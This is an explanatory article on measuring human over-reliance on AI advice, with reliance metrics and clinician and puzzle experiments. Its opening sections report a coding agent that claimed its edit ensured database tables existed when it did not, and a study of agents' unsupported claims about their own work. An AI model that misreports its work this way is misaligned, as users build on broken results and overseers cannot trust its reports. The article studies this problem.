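# Measuring over-reliance on AI assistants and checking agents' reports of their own behaviour

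## What is over-reliance, and who can observe it?

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence means accepting AI output that is wrong, or giving an AI system work it cannot do. The idea comes from research on automation in aviation, shipping and industry. Studies of people who take advice from AI programs multiplied around 2020, and researchers now apply the idea to users of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models work as agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's behalf and then report what they did. To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to know what the person did with the output and whether the output was right, and either can be hard to find out.

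*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real coding session. A developer whose program produced errors about missing database tables asked an agent to fix the database startup. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the developer objected. It found that the routine discarded every chunk of SQL, the language of database commands, because each chunk began with a comment, so the calls it had added did not create the tables.

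This developer tested the repair. If the developer had only read the report, closed the task and built the next feature on top of the repair, that would have been over-reliance. Discarding a working routine and writing the repair by hand would have been under-reliance, the rejection of correct output. Under-reliance can do as much harm, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with chatbots. Microsoft (2024) describes appropriate reliance as users accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

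People have to judge case by case whether to rely on an AI assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers with experiments on AI advice, points out that people can perform well with a highly accurate system while merely complying with it. If nine of an agent's ten reports are true, a developer who accepts all ten is right nine times without distinguishing true reports from false ones, and still over-relies on the agent by accepting the false one.

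### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley defined the basic terms in 1997, writing about operators of automated machinery. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which leads operators to monitor badly or decide wrongly, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because designers forget how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm goes off wrongly in one hour out of a hundred, operators hear about ten false alarms for every real one and learn to ignore them all. Parasuraman and Riley also blamed designers and managers for "abuse", which is automating a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform.

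*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

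Lee and See's review is also the usual source for the distinction between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A developer may distrust an agent but accept its repair because checking it would take the whole afternoon.

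Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level, and distrust falls short of it. Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. A developer who trusts an agent equally to rename a variable and to migrate a database will probably trust it too little with the first task and too much with the second. In Lee and See's terms, this developer's trust lacks functional specificity.

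A trusting disposition does not necessarily make a person careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to sort people by complacency, meaning their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. This is a single, odd result, but it is a reason not to infer over-reliance directly from a trust questionnaire. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the related possibility that in everyday chatbot use, where checking an answer takes little effort, people may check answers out of habit, however much they trust the system.

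### What language models change

Early experiments on AI advice borrowed their design from research on human advisers. A person receives a recommendation, typically a single label, and decides what to do with it. The researcher knows the correct label, so can count how often the person followed bad advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that conversations with language models do not fit this design.

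Free-form answers make reliance hard to measure. A language model asked to choose between two options may argue for both, or recommend one with reasons that are partly sound. If a user accepts the reasoning but picks the other option, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people adopt, either sentence by sentence or by counting the edits between a draft and the final text. They also suggest tracking reliance across turns, since an early suggestion can anchor the user's later decisions.

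Fluent wording makes errors harder to notice, because models state invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six model-generated citations to cases that did not exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some experienced developers also take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct once it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual parts of a program.

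Some questions, such as those about a career or a relationship, have no answer that can be checked, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose to judge reliance by its outcome. A user who relied on the model did so appropriately if they reached their goal and over-relied if they missed it. A user who ignored the model and failed under-relied if they could have succeeded only with its help. Under this definition, however, a person who follows sound career advice but loses the job through bad luck has over-relied, while a person who acts on nonsense and succeeds anyway has not. The older definition, which depends on whether the output was right, is therefore preferable wherever someone can establish that.

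Long-term use also raises a concern about dependence, the habit of letting a system do one's thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from over-reliance, which is a failure of judgement in a particular instance. Either can occur without the other, since a person may depend completely on a tool that never errs, and an occasional user may accept a false answer on the first day. But they can reinforce each other, because people who lose a skill also become less able to notice the system's mistakes.

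No one has a good estimate of how common over-reliance on language models is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted an entry only when all three models agreed that it involved over-reliance on an AI system of any kind. The yearly number of such incidents grew as AI spread, but press attention and reporting habits affect this count. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence specific to language models is thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. That explanation is plausible, but a lack of measurements is not evidence that the problem is large.

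### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about over-reliance can come from the user, an outside auditor, the agent itself, or a test or execution record. In the database case, each source would have shown a different part of what happened.

Users can see errors come back, and they know what they wanted, whether they checked, and what they did outside the chat window. But they can't reliably report their own over-reliance, because it is typically unintentional. Someone who has accepted a false report and has not yet met the consequences will sincerely describe the session as a success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude model in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted from reality while they rated the conversations favourably.

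An auditor is a third party, human or model, who judges a conversation or a piece of work without having taken part in it. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. Auditors can apply one set of criteria to far more material than any user sees. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. They counted a breakdown only where the developer objected in the chat. If the developer with the missing tables had said nothing and repaired the routine by hand, the session would have looked like a success. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses such cases, and some kinds more than others, because people complain when an agent ignores an instruction but often fix small bugs themselves without comment. Even among the 16,118 breakdowns they identified,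 90.67% had no indication in the log of whether anyone ever resolved the problem.

The agent can describe steps that nobody watched, so its account is very useful, but a false one can be very harmful. Its statements about itself, or self-reports, are of two kinds that need different checks. "I tend to run the tests before I report" is a claim about a disposition. To check it, a researcher has to watch the model on many occasions, and one skipped test does not refute it. "I have run the tests" is a claim about an event, which a researcher can check with a single log. A model could be right about its habits and still be wrong about a particular task. Event claims also vary in how much they cover. In the database case, "I added the calls" would have been true, but the agent said that the change ensured the tables would exist, which was false.

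An execution record, the log of an agent's tool calls and their results, can confirm or contradict many such claims. In the database case, the record could confirm the edit, but it took a test, restarting the server, to check whether the tables existed. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. For 56 of them, the surviving records did not establish the relevant state of the work, and the researchers could not rerun the software to find out because transcripts do not contain enough to rebuild the original environment. A test covers only the conditions under which someone runs it. Neither tool-call logs nor test results record what the user believed.

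A researcher usually needs more than one source to establish that a user over-relied on a report. They need evidence that the user accepted the report, which comes from what the user said or did, and evidence that the report was wrong, which comes most reliably from a record or a test.

### Reliability, validity and correlation

Researchers turn all of this evidence into numbers and judge those numbers by their reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when a second person applies it. Its validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose two auditors read ten work reports, mark each one "finished" or "unfinished", and agree on all ten. Both went by how confidently each report ended, and when someone runs the ten programs described in the reports, four of those marked "finished" fail. The auditors' marking is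 reliable but has poor validity as a measure of finished work, which nobody could have detected from their agreement alone.

Yang and colleagues report that dealing with a disputed claim took 12.71 minutes on average. They calculated this by adding up the recorded intervals in which the agent was responding or its tools were running. A script can produce the same figure every time, but the intervals include waiting and leave out the gap between the agent's output and the user's next message, when the user may be reading or thinking. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figure as human labour.

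Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together in a straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Researchers often express reliability as a correlation. Lee and See report that a well-known questionnaire on trust in other people had a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months, which means that people who scored high the first time tended to score high again, with many exceptions. Correlation doesn't measure whether the numbers themselves match, so if an agent graded each of its jobs two points too high, its grades would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

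In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations. Trust scores therefore accounted for only about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. The correlation also doesn't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice. A trusting participant who followed nearly every recommendation may have over-relied on the AI or may have received good advice. Researchers can tell which only by comparing each decision with the right answer.

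## How is over-reliance calculated from people's decisions?

Most experiments on AI advice ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Comparing only the final answer with the right one wouldn't show what the AI contributed, since the person might have given the same answer alone.

### Answering once or twice

In this two-step design, a participant might read a hotel review and judge it fake. The AI then labels the review genuine, and the participant either keeps the first answer or changes it. A change probably came from the advice, although people sometimes change their minds because they considered the review a second time.

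In the one-step design, the question and the advice appear together and the participant answers once. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't record what the participant would have answered alone. If the participant gives the same wrong answer as the AI, the researcher can't tell whether the advice caused the mistake or the participant would have made it anyway. The researcher can still calculate how often participants were right and how often their answers matched wrong advice. A control group that works without the AI lets the researcher estimate the advice's average effect, but not its effect on a particular decision.

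The two-step design is now standard. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies selected from 729 search results, all of them peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Twenty used two or more steps and four used one; some used both.

### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them. The last column of the table gives the number of cases in the worked example that follows.

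| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
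| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 28 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 11 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance | 30 |

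Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view and used only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. They objected that a person's final answer can match the AI's simply because the person already agreed with it, so they count only cases in which either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

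The dominance view, which two studies used, comes from a team led by Federico Cabitza that studies how technology influences doctors. Its vocabulary can mislead, since switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance", even though it is appropriate under the traditional view.

### A worked example

Suppose one person makes 100 yes/no decisions with the two-step design. In 40 cases the person's first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and the person corrects the answer in 28. In 20 cases the first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer in 9. Both are right in 30 cases and both are wrong in 10, and the person changes none of these answers.

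The person is right 50 times out of 100 alone and 67 times with the advice (28 + 9 + 30). The AI is right 70 times, so the person gained a lot from the advice but would have done slightly better by copying it every time.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for several of the usual measures. The two that belong to the appropriateness view are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) sets out both case by case.

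| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 79/100 = 79% |
| Switch fraction | changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 39/60 = 65% |
| Over-reliance rate (traditional) | wrong final answers after wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice | 21/30 = 70% |
| Under-reliance rate (traditional) | wrong final answers after right advice ÷ all cases of right advice | 12/70 = 17% |
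| RAIR | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| RSR | right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 9/20 = 0.45 |

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance between the person's first and final answers divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If a developer expects a job to take 10 days, the AI suggests 20 and the developer settles on 14, the weight of advice is 4/10, or 0.4. A developer who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1. The score is still 0.4 if the job then takes 9 days, even though the advice made the estimate worse. For yes/no questions, the measure only records whether the person switched answers.

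### Three figures for over-reliance

The AI gave this person wrong advice 30 times, and the person ended up wrong in 21 of those cases, so the traditional count puts over-reliance at 70%. But in 10 of the 21, the person had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice. Leaving these 10 out of both numbers, so that only cases in which the person began right are counted, gives 11/20, or 55%, which is also 1 minus the RSR.

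The 70% is the better measure of how often the person misses the AI's errors, because it counts all 21 that were missed. The 55% is better for measuring how often the AI leads the person to abandon a right answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because they are not a clear sign of reliance. Still, the AI may have had some effect in those 10 cases. For example, a doctor who was unsure of a wrong diagnosis might have ordered another test if the AI had not agreed with it.

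A third formula, in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, divides the 11 right answers that the person gave up by all 60 initial disagreements, which gives 18%. This figure depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI had given right advice after a wrong first answer 180 times instead of 40, the rate would have fallen to 11/200, or 5.5%, even if the person had handled wrong advice in the same way. An over-reliance percentage is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare with another study's, without knowing the denominator.

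When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Someone who switches from wrong answer B to the AI's wrong answer C has followed bad advice, but the appropriateness view does not count this case.

### Chance and small numbers

A person can get a RAIR of 0.70 or higher without judging whether the advice is right. Someone who accepts all advice scores a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who switches at random in 65% of disagreements scores about 0.65 and 0.35. The two measures add up to about 1 for anyone who pays no attention to whether the advice is right. The person in the example scores 1.15 in total, a little better than chance. This person resolved 37 of the 60 disagreements correctly, whereas random switching at the same rate would have resolved 33.

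Even this small advantage is uncertain, because the RSR rests on only 20 cases. If those cases are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66, which includes the 0.35 expected from random switching. A more accurate AI leaves fewer usable cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 100 decisions contain five cases of wrong advice, and the person's initial answer will have been right in only some of those. Experimenters often get more cases by deliberately including wrong advice.

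Researchers need to report both measures because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations listed the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than those who got no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, according to the summary in *Explain To Decide* (2023).

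An overall score for appropriate reliance can improve even when over-reliance barely changes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

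### What would a rational person have done?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the more basic objection that judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right penalises people for sensible decisions that turn out badly. In the example, the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. A person who had no way to tell when the AI was right would do best to follow it in all 60, but the traditional count would give that person an over-reliance rate of 100%.

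Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. In the example this is 39/60, or 65%. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected score. A person over-relies if their level is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below. If the cases were indistinguishable, the ideal level would be 100%, and the person in the example would be under-relying on the AI even though they accepted 70% of its errors.

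The person's score is also compared with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the better of the scores from always trusting oneself and always trusting the AI, here 70%. The benchmark is the best score someone could reach by choosing between their own answer and the AI's in each case. If the information on the screen were enough to settle every disagreement, the benchmark would be 90%, because in the remaining 10 cases both give the same wrong answer.

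Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall into two parts. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI in exactly 39 disagreements would choose 39 in which it was right and score 89%. The one point between 90% and 89% is the loss from relying on the AI at the wrong rate. The 22 points between 89% and the person's 67% are the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the 20-point gap between baseline and benchmark, which gives 0.05 and 1.10.

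A benchmark of 90% is generous because it relies on knowing how every case turned out. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group, using some of the data to check that the result is not due to chance.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because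 they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, but helping them spot its mistakes might have improved their results.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own first, as in the two-step design. The two groups were about equally accurate. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, those who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to rely on it for. Asking for a first answer therefore appears to change the behaviour that researchers want to measure,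 so results from two-step experiments may not apply to people who ask a chatbot before thinking about the question.

### When it pays not to check

Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker takes in all the available information without effort, but people have to spend time on it. Suppose an AI is wrong 30% of the time, checking an answer takes five minutes and always reveals the truth, and fixing an uncaught error later takes ten minutes. Accepting every answer unchecked would then lead to an average of three minutes of repairs per answer, which is less than the time needed to check it. A sensible person would accept every answer, including the wrong ones. If fixing an error took an hour, the average would be 18 minutes, and accepting answers unchecked would be careless.

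People do seem to weigh effort this way. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely when a mistake would matter, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. They argue that experiments should measure both the effort a decision takes and its value to the person making it.

The participants and setups in these studies affect how far the published rates apply outside the laboratory. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. A crowd worker loses little by accepting a wrong label, so the same person might be much more careful at work. But they might instead be less careful there, because they have less time or have stopped checking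 after months of good answers. Most of the studies measured single interactions, so they offer little evidence on how reliance changes over months of use.

### Influence on clinicians' diagnoses

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) tested their measures by reanalysing four studies in which clinicians diagnosed knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos, first alone and then with mostly simulated AI advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the participant numbers for the four studies add up to 314.

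One of their measures, the influence index, is the agreement between clinician and AI after the advice minus the agreement before it, both corrected for chance. In the worked example, raw agreement rises from 40% to 79%. If the person and the AI each say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 40% becomes −0.20 and 79% becomes 0.58, so the influence index is 0.78.

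The knee study shows why the correction is useful. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 71% of cases, but two independent judges with their accuracies (79% for the radiologists on their own and 80% for the AI) would agree on about 67% of yes/no questions anyway. The radiologists changed only 6% of their diagnoses, and the influence index was approximately zero. In the X-ray study, agreement was almost the same, at 72%, but the index was 0.27.

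Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which a clinician rightly switched or rightly refused to switch. It also counts cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed, if the clinician's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. In the worked example, the score could range from 37% to 77%, depending on how the person's confidence changed in the 40 cases of agreement. Another measure, appropriate influence, compares this score with the score expected by chance, and a value of 0 means no better than chance.

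Appropriate influence was negative in three of the four studies. In the X-ray study it was −0.22, although the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled with the AI's help. The way the measure handles confidence may partly explain the negative scores. A doctor who is right, sees the AI agree and stays equally confident does not count as relying appropriately, yet the chance calculation assumes that confidence always rises or falls. Unchanged ratings must be common on a six-point scale, where a doctor who starts at six cannot go higher, and each one lowers the score.

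Two papers from the same research group also give conflicting results. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) applies the same formula for appropriate reliance to the same four sets of studies as Campagner and colleagues. The scores nearly match for the knee scans, 0.27 against 0.28, but for the heart traces it reports 0.17 where Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. *Calibrating Reliance* suggests that a score below 0.20 calls for corrective measures, so the heart-trace system would need them according to one paper and be well above the threshold according to the other. Until someone explains the difference, the influence index is the safer of the new measures, since it does not depend on confidence ratings.

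Cabitza and colleagues conclude that clinicians' neglect of good advice is a bigger obstacle than their acceptance of bad advice. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. But all of these studies asked for a diagnosis before showing the advice. Doctors may be reluctant to drop a diagnosis they have just made, and they might defer more if they saw the AI's advice first.

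### Measuring reliance in longer work

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the work an AI tool saved in tasks such as building an application, where a person doesn't give one first answer and one final answer. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and turns them into a list of steps. A language model picks out the steps in which the person used the AI, and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI, the offloading score is (m − n)/m. Suppose a developer took 10 steps, two of them with AI help, and those two would have taken 12 steps by hand. Then m is 20 and the score is 0.5.

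The measure depends on whether the imagined steps are realistic. Human raters judged more than 85% of a sample at least plausible (three or more points out of five). The imagined workflows also resembled real human workflows for the same task more than they resembled real workflows for related tasks. The scores fell, as they should, when Padmakumar and colleagues removed some of the AI-assisted steps, and stayed about the same when they reworded the steps or used a different language model.

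They then ran an experiment with 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The mean score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 18 times in 1,000 if time pressure had no effect). The developers' own ratings of their mental workload hardly differed between the groups.

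Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than existing measures, but the evidence for this is weaker. The share of code that came from the AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group (0.152 against 0.052), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). With 40 participants, one result just inside the conventional threshold and another just outside it do not show that one measure is better. The score also weights all steps equally, so a minute of typing can count as much as an hour of design.

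A high offloading score does not by itself show over-reliance, because it doesn't measure whether the AI's work was right or whether the person should have done the work themselves. To identify over-reliance, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about how their own application worked, and had a language model grade the answers. They proposed calling reliance excessive once offloading reaches the point where understanding usually drops below a set level. Across all participants, though, offloading and understanding were barely related (correlation −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 only after the researchers excluded a cluster of 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Five of the 11 said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build, so they may well have been learning from it. But removing people who combine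 high offloading with high understanding will make offloading appear harmful to understanding in almost any data set, so the proposed threshold needs to be tested on new participants.

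## What do people do when the AI is wrong?

Researchers who study how people respond to an AI's mistakes usually choose questions that the model gets wrong or plant errors, either by instructing the model to give false answers or by editing its output. In most of these experiments, people accepted much of the false advice, and doctors did too.

### Film questions the model could not answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle the character Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online texts rarely mention such details, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In each of the five experiments, some participants had access to the model's answers and others had no AI. Everyone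 could decline to answer.

Participants in the first experiment could ask the live model the question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used recorded answers. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question.

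| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

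People with AI access almost stopped declining to answer, and most of their answers were wrong. Among unpaid participants in experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40% of all questions without AI access to 87% with it. Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI access and 75.9 with it.

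The payment rule makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would do less to make people decline to answer when AI was available. Payment did make people ask for advice a little less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3).

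Showing the advice unasked made little difference, probably because people who had the choice asked for it on most questions anyway.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in declining can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were frequently right on the other five, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a correct answer. Guo and colleagues' objection to counting every accepted error as a bad decision applies here too. The scoring may also have widened the accuracy gap slightly, because "a car" was accepted as an answer to the question about Monica's vehicle, so a vague guess could score better than the model's "Fiat 500".

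Press reports have combined results from different experiments. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that the rate of declining to answer fell from 44% to 3% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first result comes from experiment 1b and the second from experiment 2, where only 17% declined without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect this rate was low because asking people for a confidence rating encouraged them to guess.

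### "Cognitive surrender"

A study can't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad if its AI is nearly always wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used both kinds of advice. Their 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

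Participants could consult a chat assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in a university laboratory with 359 people, who opened the chat on a little over half the questions. On those questions, they followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, which press accounts round to 93% and 80%. Across all the questions for which the assistant was set to give a wrong answer, participants adopted it about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). In the second experiment, people working without time pressure followed 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones.

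Even on the questions where people opened the chat, the 80% overstates how many mistakes the AI caused, because the planted errors were ones people tend to make by themselves. The 121 participants without an assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with an assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Across all questions, people with the faulty assistant therefore scored 14.3 percentage points lower than people without one. If the assistant made no difference on questions where people didn't open it, faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So for every 100 wrong answers people consulted, they followed about 80 but lost only about 27 correct answers they would otherwise have given.

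Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. Participants over-relied on it, but their average accuracy still rose, to roughly 51%, because its correct answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt.

### Doctors with faulty advice

The film questions and puzzles required no professional skill, and little depended on the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted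 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These figures average over all six cases, only three of which were altered for the second group. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the altered cases was about 28 points.

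The trial shows that faulty advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice did, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse they were than the physicians' unaided work. A physician who recognised a bad recommendation and reasoned alone could still score lower than one who had received good help. Shaw and Nave's puzzle study did include an unaided group, which separates the effect of losing good help from the effect of being misled. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower with faulty advice than with accurate advice. Of those points, 25.2 came from losing good help and only 14.3 from doing worse than with no assistant.

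Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

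### From susceptibility to harm

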